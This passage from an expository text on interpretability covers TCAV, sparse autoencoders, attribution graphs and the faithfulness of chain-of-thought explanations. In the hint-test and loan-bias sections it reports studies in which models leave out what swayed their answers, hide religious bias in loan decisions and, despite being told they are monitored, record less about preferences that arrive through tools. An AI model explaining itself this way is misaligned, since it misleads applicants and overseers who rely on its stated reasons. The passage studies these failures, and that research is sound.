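Kim and colleagues' method, TCAV, combines a probe with a measure of how the output responds. Suppose an analyst wants to know whether stripes matter when a network recognises zebras. The analyst collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, then trains a linear classifier to separate the activations the two sets produce at one layer. The concept activation vector $v$ has length 1 and points at right angles to the classifier's boundary, towards the striped pictures' activations.

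The next step is to calculate, for each zebra picture $x$, how the zebra score would change if the activations moved slightly in that direction. This is the directional derivative

$$S(x) = \nabla h\big(f(x)\big) \cdot v$$

where $f(x)$ is the layer's activations and $h$ is the rest of the network, which turns them into a zebra score. With two units and $v = (0.6, 0.8)$, a picture with gradient $(1, -0.5)$ gives $0.6 - 0.4 = 0.2$, so more "stripedness" would raise the score. A picture with gradient $(0.2, -0.5)$ gives −0.28, so it would lower it. The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which $S(x)$ is positive:

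$$\text{TCAV} = \frac{|\{x \in X : S(x) > 0\}|}{|X|}$$

If 80 of 100 zebra pictures have a positive derivative, the score is 0.8. The score ignores the size of each effect, so a concept that raises the network's zebra output by a tiny amount for every picture still gets 1.

Even a meaningless set of pictures produces a vector, so the analyst repeats the procedure, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and uses a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5. In one layer, "dotted" had a high score for zebras but failed this test. The concepts that passed included "red" for fire engines and, more worryingly, "female" for aprons, although the networks had never been trained on gender labels.

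Kim and colleagues also trained networks on pictures with captions and estimated how much each network relied on the image by testing it on pictures without captions. TCAV scores closely matched those estimates. When 50 people used attribution heatmaps to judge whether the image or the caption mattered more, they were right 52% of the time, barely better than guessing. They were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

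The method is weakest in how it names the vector. When Kim and colleagues used a "CEO" vector to sort pictures of stripes, pinstripes came first, probably because of the suits in the example photographs. The derivative is causal evidence about a small change in one direction, but only correlation in the examples links that direction to the word "CEO". An analyst might therefore conclude that a network relied on the concept of a CEO when it was responding to suits.

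### Sparse autoencoders

Probes and TCAV require the analyst to choose a concept in advance. Looking at units one by one avoids this, but many units respond to several unrelated things. A likely reason is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has units by giving each concept a direction across many of them. Some researchers instead build networks designed to be easier to read, such as concept bottleneck models and weight-sparse transformers.

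A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that looks for these directions in an existing model without labels. It turns the activations $h$ into a much longer list of numbers, $z$, and then tries to rebuild $h$ from that list:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat h = W_d z + b_d$$

Each entry of $z$ is a feature, and the matching column of $W_d$ is its direction. In the standard version, training minimises

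$$\|h - \hat h\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity penalty, which favours using few features at a time. The directions have a fixed length because the autoencoder could otherwise lower the penalty by making them longer and the feature values smaller.

Suppose a layer has two units with activations (1.2, 1.6), and the autoencoder has features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It could rebuild the activations exactly with 1.2 of the first and 1.6 of the second, or with 2 of the third. If $\lambda$ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.28 for the pair and 0.2 for the single feature, so training favours the single feature. The best value for that feature is 1.95, because lowering it from 2 to 1.95 reduces the penalty by more than it increases the error. The reconstruction is therefore slightly wrong even in this ideal case.

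### Negative results and replies

A sparse autoencoder can have a low loss without finding the concepts a model uses, so researchers have tested whether its features help with practical tasks. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind used these features to detect harmful requests to the language model Gemma 2. They trained probes on some kinds of request and tested them on others, including requests disguised with new jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to bypass a model's refusals.

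Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect, even on the new kinds of request. A probe limited to one autoencoder feature couldn't even fit the training data. With about 20 features, a probe did well on familiar requests but distinctly worse on new ones, and further training of the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half the gap. Ordinary probes also did worse when Smith and colleagues trained them on the autoencoder's reconstructions, which suggests that the autoencoder had discarded useful information. The features did help the team find and remove an accidental formatting difference between the harmful and harmless examples. The team gave fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority but kept them as a tool.

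*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, presented at a machine-learning conference the same year, also compared sparse autoencoders with simple baselines. The autoencoders sometimes did better on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of simpler methods brought no consistent improvement. Simpler methods were also about as good at finding accidental correlations and poor-quality data. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the same researchers acknowledge that a future version may prove useful.

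Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, replied to the DeepMind team that these probing experiments test the wrong claim, because even an autoencoder that broke activations down perfectly into concepts people understand might not produce probes that work better on new data. Another commenter suggested that the model's own concept might differ slightly from harmful intent as the test defined it, so a feature could describe the model correctly and still do badly on the test. A member of the team answered that the probing result was only one of several disappointments, and that successes should not be so hard to find with a really good tool.

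Marks is right that a failure at classification doesn't show the features are false. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether autoencoders find true features, using artificial data whose features they knew. The autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features. Real activations may differ from the artificial data, but this result is harder to dismiss as a poor choice of task. The strongest remaining case for sparse autoencoders is that they suggest hypotheses, which researchers then have to test in other ways.

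### Circuits and attribution graphs

A circuit is a set of features or units that work together to produce some behaviour. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, March 2025) describes how researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, trace circuits in language models. They use transcoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders. An autoencoder rebuilds a layer's activations, while a transcoder imitates the calculation that turns a layer's input into its output. In Anthropic's version, each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one.

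Replacing the original units with these features produces a replacement model. For a small 18-layer language model, the largest replacement model predicted the same next token as the original in 50% of tests. Ameisen and colleagues used only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, so that easy cases didn't inflate the figure. The replacement isn't accurate enough to stand in for the original, so for each prompt they study, they add correction terms, called error nodes, that make the outputs match exactly. They also hold fixed the attention patterns, which determine how information moves between tokens.

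They then draw an attribution graph, whose nodes are mainly the active features, the tokens of the prompt, the error nodes and the possible outputs. The strength of the link from feature $s$ to feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ is the weight between them. A feature with an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.5 contributes 1 to the next feature's total. Even a short prompt can produce millions of links, so software removes the least influential parts. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten, while the graph accounts for about 20% less of the behaviour.

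*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from 2024. The model completed one prompt, "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and these combined with features for "capital" to favour "Austin". The graph also showed a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the model used a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

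The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it by changing activations in the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features, found with a similar prompt about Oakland, it answered "Sacramento". This is much stronger evidence than a probe detecting "Texas" would give, because changing the intermediate step changed the answer in the predicted way.

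Lindsey and colleagues judged that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published are successes, and even these cover only a small part of what the model does. Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the graphs' predictions of how strongly features influence each other and the effects they measured, but the replacement model diverged further from the original over successive layers. The method also holds attention fixed, which hides some of the most interesting steps. When Claude correctly chose "(B) 1945" as the end of the Second World War, the graph showed that it answered "B" because a "correct answer" had followed that letter, but not how it recognised 1945 as correct.

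### Readable but unused

In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues, also at Anthropic, published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which separates what an analyst can read in a model from what the model uses. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, turns the activations at a layer into a ranked list of words. For layer $\ell$ it calculates

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

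$J_\ell$ is the average effect, over 1,000 prompts, of a small change to the layer-$\ell$ activation at position $t$ on the final layer at the same or a later position, $t'$. Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ and applying the model's usual output step gives a score for every token. The highest-scoring tokens are those that the activation tends to make the model produce, either next or later.

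For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such prompts, swaps produced the intended answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

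They also found directions for the unspoken concepts by the usual method of averaging activations, and split each direction into a part made of lens directions and a remainder. The lens part typically accounted for only 10–15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28% of trials, and in only 6% when they prevented the lens part from changing as a result. Most of what an ordinary probe would detect therefore had little effect of its own on these answers.

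Whether the model uses a concept can also depend on the task. When it read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the lens whatever the task. Swapping it for "French" changed the answer when the question asked for the language or for a famous author who wrote in it. But when asked to continue the passage, the model still wrote fluent Spanish. An analyst who relied on the word list alone would have thought "Spanish" mattered equally in all three tasks.

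The lens covers only concepts that fit in a single token, and its output is mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of the layers. The term "global workspace" in the title comes from a theory of consciousness, but the paper takes no position on whether models have experiences.

### Who can use these explanations

TCAV is the easiest of these methods for someone outside machine learning, because a user can define a concept with examples and read the result as one number. Kim and colleagues tried it on a network that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. The network often graded mild cases too high, and TCAV showed that it gave weight to a type of aneurysm in mild disease that doctors associate with the next grade up. A doctor they consulted said she would like to tell the model to give these aneurysms less weight. One doctor's reaction is slim evidence, but it shows a specialist using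 medical knowledge to interpret an error, though she would still need a developer to correct it.

Attribution graphs require much more skill. Even after pruning, a graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of links. Lindsey and colleagues, who developed the method, found the raw graphs of little use without an interactive interface, which also takes time to learn. They estimate that, when the method works, a trained person can spot key mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually grasp the overall picture in one to two hours, with more time needed for testing. At that rate, a bank that refused 1,000 applicants a month would need 1,000 to 2,000 hours of expert work to read a graph for each, and Applicant B would still not learn how much more to save.

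Developers and specialist researchers are therefore the main audience for now. Outside auditors can join them if they have access to the model's weights. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software that draws attribution graphs for popular models with public weights, but auditors can't use it on a model whose weights are private. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method could easily miss a dangerous mechanism, so an auditor who finds nothing has only weak evidence that a model is safe.

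Labels written by a language model could help more people understand features. A feature is a direction, and someone has to study the passages that activate it to learn what it represents. Nobody can do that by hand for the 30 million features in the Claude 3.5 Haiku study, so researchers usually give a language model some of the passages and have it propose a short description. A bank manager who couldn't interpret the direction could then read the label "Texas" and follow the path from Dallas to Austin.

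But the manager would see only the label, not the evidence for it. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from automatic labels and generally found human ones more reliable. Any short label also leaves things out. One of the "Texas" features responded to law and government in Texas, and a feature grouped under "Michael Jordan" responded more strongly to the word "synergy". Readers who see only the labels would miss this, though a specialist can find it by reading the passages.

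Quality scores for labels can also mislead. Smith and colleagues point out that a simple average counts every feature equally, however often it is active. Suppose 99 rarely active features have labels that score 0.9, and one very common feature has a label that scores 0.2. The average is 0.89. If the common feature accounts for half of all activations, an average weighted by frequency is 0.55, which is closer to the label quality a reader would encounter.

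## Explanations written in ordinary language

A label such as "Texas" may be enough to describe a feature inside a network, but a refused loan applicant needs whole sentences. Suppose a bank sends applicant B a letter with the sentence "We refused your loan mainly because your income was low." Software can produce that sentence in three very different ways, and B can't tell from the letter which one the bank used.

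The bank could train a text generator on explanations that people wrote. The generator would learn to sound like a loan officer without learning to describe what the bank's model did with B's figures. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues list two public collections of human explanations, e-SNLI and CoS-E, as standards for testing plausibility.

The bank could instead ask a large language model to decide on B's application and give reasons. A model's explanation of its own answer is called a self-explanation. The model generates the reasons like any other text, so they need not match the calculation behind the decision.

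The bank could instead keep its own loan model, compute SHAP values for B, and have a language model explain them in a letter. The language model then has no part in the decision. Anyone who has the SHAP values can check the letter against them, but even an accurate letter will mislead B if the SHAP values are misleading.

### Planting a hint

Researchers have mostly tested self-explanations by planting a reason and checking whether the model mentions it. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a note that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the change, so a complete explanation would mention it. The score is

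$$\frac{\text{switches to the hinted answer where the explanation acknowledges the hint}}{\text{all switches to the hinted answer}}$$

The explanation is usually the chain of thought, the working that a model writes out before its final answer.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) credits Miles Turpin and colleagues with introducing this approach in 2023. They found that suggestions from a supposed expert swayed models, even though the models' chains of thought never mentioned the suggestions. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tried six kinds of hint on two reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought. When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

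Young ran a similar test on 12 models whose weights are public, using 498 questions and the same six kinds of hint. The five kinds that added text to the question changed 10,276 answers. To measure acknowledgement, Young used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, as a judge, and separately searched for keywords, passing unclear cases to a panel of three other language models.

| Model | Acknowledged, by keywords and panel | Acknowledged, by Claude Sonnet 4 |
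|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 98.9% | 68.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.6% | 89.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.8% | 74.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94.7% | 84.9% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 71.9% | 81.0% |
| QwQ-32B | 66.5% | 56.3% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 37.1% | 39.7% |
| All 12 models | 82.6% | 69.7% |

The choice of judge affects the ranking as well as the rates. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 models by keyword search but seventh by Claude's judgement. The keyword search counted any mention of the hint, whereas Claude judged whether the reasoning relied on it. For hints about a professor's opinion, the keyword search gave 97.3% and Claude gave 53.9%. Many chains of thought evidently mention the professor without giving the professor's opinion as a reason for the answer.

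Young's 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1 is also nearly double the figure from Chen and colleagues. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, the model may have changed, and the new judge defined acknowledgement more broadly. The rate from one of these tests therefore depends on the hints and the judge as well as the model. The kind of hint can make a large difference. In a logic-puzzle study that Young cites, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

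People who read only the final answer learn even less. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of chains of thought acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6% of final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young takes this gap as a sign that models systematically suppress the acknowledgement. A simpler explanation is that the final answers were often brief because the prompt asked the model to select one option. Either way, an auditor would need to see both the chain of thought and the letter B received.

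Hints can also reach a model from outside the question. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models information about a person's preferences, such as their political views, either in the user's message or in the output of a lookup tool. Sometimes the information was a plain summary, and sometimes the model had to infer the preference from emails or browsing history.

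They then took only the answers that matched the preference and measured how often the chain of thought recorded a decision to adapt the answer to it. Every model recorded this decision less often when the information came through the tool than when it came in the message, and less often when the model had to infer the preference. On a scale from 0 to 1, the difference between message and tool ranged from 0.08 to 0.77. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning didn't reliably reduce this difference.

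Some answers may have matched the preference by coincidence. Gema and colleagues limited this by using only cases in which the model took no firm position without the information. Their standard is stricter than Young's keyword search, because a chain of thought that merely mentions the preference doesn't count. The result still matters for a bank whose software reads an applicant's file through a tool, since the chain of thought may leave out what in the file swayed the decision.

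### What a missing hint shows

A hint test can show that an explanation left out something that affected the answer. It can't show this with certainty for every question, because adding any text to a prompt can change the answer by chance. It also doesn't show that the model's stated reasons were false.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that researchers have mistaken incomplete explanations for unfaithful ones, since any short account of a large network has to leave things out. In their hint tests on three small models, at least 80% of the explanations failed to mention the hint. Replacing the chain of thought with three dots changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings, so the text had contributed to those answers even though it didn't mention the hint.

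That is good evidence that the chain of thought contributed to the answer, but an invented argument can contribute too. If a model writes that B's debts are too high and then refuses the loan because of that sentence, the sentence affected the decision, even though it may not show what led the model to write it.

Zaman and Srivastava also generated many explanations for each question. With hints about a professor, the chance that at least one of 16 explanations mentioned the hint reached nearly 90% for one model. They see this as a sign of incompleteness, since a model that never disclosed the hint wouldn't improve with more attempts. But even a low rate of disclosure produces a high figure after 16 attempts. If each explanation independently had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention would be

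$$1 - (1 - 0.13)^{16} \approx 0.89$$

B gets only one letter. The figure stayed below 50% for the other two models, and extra attempts hardly helped for hints hidden in formatting or metadata.

For a refused applicant, an incomplete explanation can be as harmful as a false one. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested seven language models on decisions that included 2,500 artificial loan applications. They made two versions of each application that differed in one characteristic. When the difference was a single sentence about the applicant's religion, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. In one pair of applications, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in one version and as outweighed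 by good credit in the other.

The model gave one response to each version, so chance could explain the difference within any single pair, but it is very unlikely to explain the difference across all 2,500 pairs. An applicant who read only the model's explanation would try to reduce their debts and would have no reason to suspect that religion played a part.

Tests that use planted hints may also be a poor guide to how faithful explanations are in ordinary use. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) cites a training method that improved results by 35 percentage points on hint tests but by only 2 on a broader set of questions. A developer could train a model to mention hints from professors and answer keys without making its explanations of loan decisions any more faithful.

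### Predicting the next decision

A good explanation should also help people predict what the model will do in a similar case. If a model's stated reason for refusing B is low income, an observer would expect the model to be more likely to accept an applicant with the same savings and a higher income.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turned this into a measure. Five other language models predicted how a model would answer a slightly changed question, first without its explanation of the original answer and then with it. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

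$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

NSG stands for normalized simulatability gain. If predictions are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, accuracy rises by 9 of a possible 30 percentage points, so NSG is 0.3.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases, with tasks such as diagnosing heart disease and predicting who earns more than $50,000. Every model's explanations helped, with NSG between 11% and about 37%. But between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictions made with them were wrong. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to either carry on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It carried on, and explained that it avoided taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved despite that explanation.

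A model's own explanations also worked better than explanations that other models, even stronger ones, wrote for the same answer. Mayne and colleagues think this is partly because models have privileged knowledge of themselves. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, takes the opposite view, that language models have no access to the processes that generate their outputs, and also warns that asking for an explanation may change the decision. The experiment doesn't settle whether models have this self-knowledge, because the same weights produce the explanation and the later decisions. Both may reflect the same associations even if the model can't observe its own calculations.

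Larger models may explain themselves better, depending on the test. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to edit an input so that their own answer would change. Each doubling in size was associated with a 12-point increase in how often the edit worked. But Young found almost no relationship between size and acknowledging hints, and Mayne and colleagues found no clear trend among commercial models. Finding an edit that changes an answer is evidently a different skill from reporting what caused the answer. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) had already found that faithfulness depended heavily on the model and the dataset.

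Anyone who can run the model can test its explanation directly. Karvonen and colleagues built software that does this by editing prompts. The language model Gemma 3 had misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. When the software renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error occurred in only 1 of 30 attempts, so the original names had been causing the error. Each investigation costs about $1 to $2, which an auditor looking into B's refusal could afford, though B would need access to the model to do the same.

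Researchers increasingly use more than one measure. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) reports hint acknowledgement, NSG and a third score that compares each concept's effect on the answer with how often the explanation cites that concept as an influence.

### XstrAI: one record, three readers

A system that rewrites SHAP values in ordinary language doesn't depend on whether a language model can report its own reasons. It has to make the values readable while preserving the evidence they contain. Explingo, an earlier system, writes the same short text for every reader and uses a second language model to grade it for accuracy, completeness, fluency and conciseness.

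*Who Are You Explaining To?* (Musicco, Lombardi and colleagues, August 2026) presents XstrAI, a system that writes separate texts for clinicians, patients and data scientists. All three texts are based on one fixed record of the case, which holds the prediction, the input values, the SHAP values and limits on what the text may claim. For each audience, a language model called the Framer plans the order, tone and cautions. The Narrator then writes the text, and the Reviewer checks it against the record and can send it back up to twice.

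The review caught an error in one draft of a patient's text about a stroke prediction. The draft listed all the top factors as reasons for the positive result, but two of them, hypertension and gender, had negative SHAP values, so they had lowered the risk score. The Reviewer gave the draft 2 out of 5 and told the Narrator to separate the factors that raised the score from those that lowered it.

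Musicco and colleagues tested XstrAI on 208 cases of diabetes and stroke prediction, comparing it with Explingo and ten simpler versions of XstrAI. Two of the ten used a single prompt with no audience in mind, and six used a single prompt that named one of the three audiences. The other two wrote a general text and then revised it. Three other language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1, ranked all 14 texts for each case and audience.

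XstrAI's texts ranked first for clinicians and patients but third for data scientists, behind both single prompts that named that audience. Musicco and colleagues think data scientists mainly want exact values, rankings and directions, which a single dense prompt supplies well. The ranking for clinicians is the least reliable because the three judges agreed much less about it. The researchers attribute this to legitimate differences in clinical style, but the rankings alone aren't enough to rule out noise.

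The comparison was also narrower than the number 11 suggests. Only two baselines were written for any given audience, and the rest were general or meant for someone else. A text written for data scientists is easy to outperform when the reader is a patient.

In the small human study, five medical specialists, five data professionals and five laypeople standing in for patients each rated six texts on a five-point scale. All the texts came from XstrAI, so the study can't show that people prefer them to a baseline. The table combines these ratings with an automatic comparison of the texts and the record, where a score of 1 means complete agreement.

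| Result for XstrAI | Clinician | Patient | Data scientist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank among 14 texts | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Agreement on input values | 0.998 | 0 | 0.994 |
| Agreement on direction (raised or lowered the score) | 1.000 | 0.698 | 1.000 |
| Agreement on order of importance | 0.989 | 0.789 | 0.988 |
| "I understood the factors" (out of 5) | 4.7 | 4.2 | 3.9 |
| "It increased my trust" (out of 5) | 4.1 | 3.0 | 3.3 |

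### Can wording change without content?

XstrAI deliberately leaves input values out of the patient texts, so the zero is expected. The direction score is more worrying. The single prompts that named patients as the audience scored about 0.99, so XstrAI's more elaborate procedure preserved less of this information. The score doesn't distinguish a reversed direction from one that the text left unclear, but either could mislead a patient. The fixed record guarantees only that every writer starts with the same evidence.

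In the patient texts, the order of importance was deliberately changed. Factors that people can change, such as body mass index, were moved up by an average of 0.62 places, and the others, such as age, were moved down by 0.31. This order may be more useful, but a patient who assumes that the most important factor comes first will misunderstand the prediction. It is also in tension with the Reviewer's rule against lifestyle advice, because putting weight first hints at such advice.

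The loan case shows the difference between changing an explanation's wording and changing its content. With applicant A as the baseline, B's SHAP values are −0.35 for income and −0.15 for savings. The bank could give a data scientist those numbers and tell B in a letter that income counted against B most, followed by savings. The letter would omit the figures but keep the directions and the order. If the bank put savings first because B can change them more easily, it would change what B believes about the decision. The bank could avoid this by listing "what mattered most" and "what you may be able to change" under separate headings.

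A practical test would be to check each version for which inputs raised the score, which lowered it and which mattered most. A shorter version may leave some of these questions unanswered, but it should never lead to a different answer. Someone also has to decide which facts every version must include, because a stroke patient who hears only about the factors that raised the score may think that none lowered it.

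Different audiences may also need different evidence. Bello and colleagues propose a framework in which a language model writes for non-experts only after explanation methods, domain knowledge and interaction with users have shaped the explanation. XstrAI's three texts all describe how much each input contributed, which is what SHAP measures. A text could tell B how much more to save only if the record also showed that B's total was 0.3 below the threshold.

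## Networks designed to be understood

A letter to applicant B can only be as accurate as the evidence behind it. So far, most of that evidence has come from methods applied to a trained model. Developers can instead restrict a network's design before training so that part of its calculation serves as the explanation. Whether this makes the network understandable depends on which of three common standards researchers apply.

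### Three levels of transparency

Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* defines three kinds of transparency. Simulatability, the strict standard that the five-point scorecard met, requires that a person can work through the whole model in a reasonable time. Decomposability requires that every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning, like a decision tree's test for whether a patient's blood pressure is over 150. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training process. Training a linear model provably leads to a unique solution, but there is no such guarantee for deep networks.

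By Lipton's definitions, a simulatable model need not be decomposable or algorithmically transparent, although Barredo Arrieta and colleagues claim that it must be both because each level contains the one before. Suppose a bank's model adds up two unlabelled figures from a data broker. Anyone can do the sum, but nobody at the bank knows what the figures mean, so the model is simulatable but not decomposable. The loan model with one hidden unit is just as easy to work through, but it lacks algorithmic transparency. If training started with the hidden unit off for every past applicant, small changes to its incoming weights would not affect any score, so the unit would stay off.

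The claim is easier to defend under Barredo Arrieta and colleagues' own definitions. They describe algorithmic transparency mainly as the user's ability to understand how a model gets from input to output, and a calculation that someone can do by hand will normally meet that definition. They also expect a simulatable model to have readable inputs, which rules out the anonymous figures. The levels are therefore nested largely by definition. Even so, their example of algorithmic transparency, the error surface of a linear model, concerns training. Other authors are split between the same two meanings. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) applies the term to the procedure that produces an output, and *On Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (2020) applies it to training.

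The nesting is more useful for describing what happens as a model grows. People can work through a small tree as a whole, but they can only read a larger one question by question. If the questions also combine inputs in complicated ways, people need mathematical tools to understand the tree. Linear models pass through the same stages as the number of inputs grows.

Additive models are a good standard for judging deep networks because they are more flexible than linear models but still easy to take apart. Each input has its own curve, and the score is the sum of the curves:

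$$f(x) = \beta + \sum_i f_i(x_i)$$

*Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) gives them as an example of a mostly decomposable model. A loan officer could look up an applicant's income on one graph and see what it contributes, regardless of the applicant's savings.

### Additive and self-explaining networks

Neural additive models, which Agarwal and colleagues introduced in 2020, use a small neural network for each curve. The networks' weights are still unreadable, but each network has only one input, so a graph shows everything it does.

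Additive models can't represent interactions between inputs, such as the cap in the loan model. Because of the cap, raising income from 0 to 1 adds 1 to the score when savings are 0 but adds nothing when savings are 1. For the four applicants whose income and savings are each 0 or 1, the best additive fit is $0.25 + 0.5x_1 + 0.5x_2$, which gets every score wrong by 0.25. But the cap doesn't affect the bank's decisions, so the additive formula $x_1 + x_2$ would be enough to reproduce them.

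Self-explaining networks, from Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola in 2018, let the weights vary from case to case:

$$f(x) = \sum_i \theta_i(x)\, h_i(x)$$

Each $h_i(x)$ is a concept that the network learns, and $\theta_i(x)$ is its weight for this input. Without a further restriction, the formula could represent almost anything and the weights would mean little, so training penalises weights that change abruptly between similar inputs. The loan model would incur that penalty because its weights jump at the cap between (1, 1) for B and (0, 0), with an added constant of 1, for A.

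Self-explaining networks learn concepts that nobody has named in advance, so these may not match the ones people use. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trained linear probes to find known medical concepts in a self-explaining network that graded knee x-rays. The probes' average error was 0.676, about the same as the 0.680 for an ordinary network. A network trained on those concepts had an error of about 0.53.

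### Attention and B-cos networks

Transformers already contain weights that look like an explanation. At each step, an attention layer mixes information from different tokens:

$$h = \sum_i \alpha_i v_i, \qquad \sum_i \alpha_i = 1$$

where $v_i$ is the information from token $i$ and $\alpha_i$ is its attention weight. It is tempting to read a large $\alpha_i$ as "this word mattered". But suppose three words have values of 0, 1 and 2. Putting all the weight on the middle word gives 1, and so does splitting it equally between the other two. Two attention patterns with no word in common can therefore produce the same output.

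Jain and Wallace argued in 2019 that attention is not explanation. In the text classifiers they tested, attention weights often agreed poorly with gradient-based measures of importance, and Jain and Wallace could often find very different weights that hardly changed the prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year that these alternatives were artificial, because they came from a separate search for each text instead of from a trained model. They also pointed out that a second explanation doesn't make the first one false. But on some datasets they found that equal weights for all words worked about as well as learned ones, so attention could hardly explain those predictions.

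Much of the disagreement is about what attention weights are supposed to explain. They describe exactly how one layer mixed its inputs. But in the upper layers of a transformer, the representation at each word's position also contains information from other words, so a large weight on that position doesn't show that the word itself mattered.

B-cos networks, which Böhle, Fritz and Schiele introduced for images in 2022, build the explanation into every unit. A B-cos unit reduces its weighted sum when the input and the weights point in different directions:

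$$\text{B-cos}(x; w) = (w \cdot x)\,\big|\cos(x, w)\big|^{B-1}$$

Here $w$ has length 1 and $B$ is greater than 1. For the input (3, 4) and $B = 2$, a unit with weights (0.6, 0.8) points in the same direction as the input and gives 5. An ordinary linear unit with weights (1, 0) would give 3, but here that is multiplied by the cosine, 0.6, to give 1.8. Training has to align the weights with patterns in the images to get a large output, so pictures of the weights tend to look like the object.

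The network is equivalent to a single weighted sum, $f(x) = W(x)\,x$, with weights that depend on the input. Because there are no biases, the pixels' contributions add up to the output, whereas layer-wise relevance propagation assigned applicant A's whole score to a bias. Böhle and colleagues reported accuracy similar to that of ordinary networks on ImageNet, a standard image collection. The weights are exact only for the given image, because changing a pixel also changes $W(x)$. A pixel's contribution is therefore not the amount by which the score would fall without it.

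### Prototypes that look alike only to the network

Rudin favours a design that compares parts of a picture with parts of training pictures. In ProtoPNet, which she developed with Chen and others, an extra layer learns prototypes such as the typical head of a blue jay. For a new picture, the network measures how similar its best-matching part is to each prototype, and the score for a species is a weighted sum of these similarities:

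$$\text{score}_c = \sum_j w_{cj}\, s_j(x)$$

In Rudin's example, the network recognises a clay-coloured sparrow by its head, throat, feathers and underside. Birdwatchers explain identifications in much the same way. Rudin reports that such networks are harder to train but about as accurate as the networks they are based on.

The sum accurately describes the last step, but "similar" means similar in the network's internal numbers. In the loan model, the hidden unit had the same value for B as for an applicant with no savings, although a loan officer would see them as different. Similarly, in 2021 Hoffmann and colleagues made barely visible changes to pictures of birds, and a prototype of a bird's head then matched the bird's belly. They also showed that image compression could affect the similarities.

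Rudin criticises heatmaps because they show where the relevant pixels are but not how the network uses them. In her example, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" are almost identical for the same picture. A prototype adds a comparison, but even when the match is sensible, a birdwatcher who sees two heads side by side can't tell whether the network matched their colour, shape or texture.

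### Concept bottlenecks

Concept bottleneck models remove that doubt by using concepts with names. The model has two stages:

$$\hat c = g(x), \qquad \hat y = f(\hat c)$$

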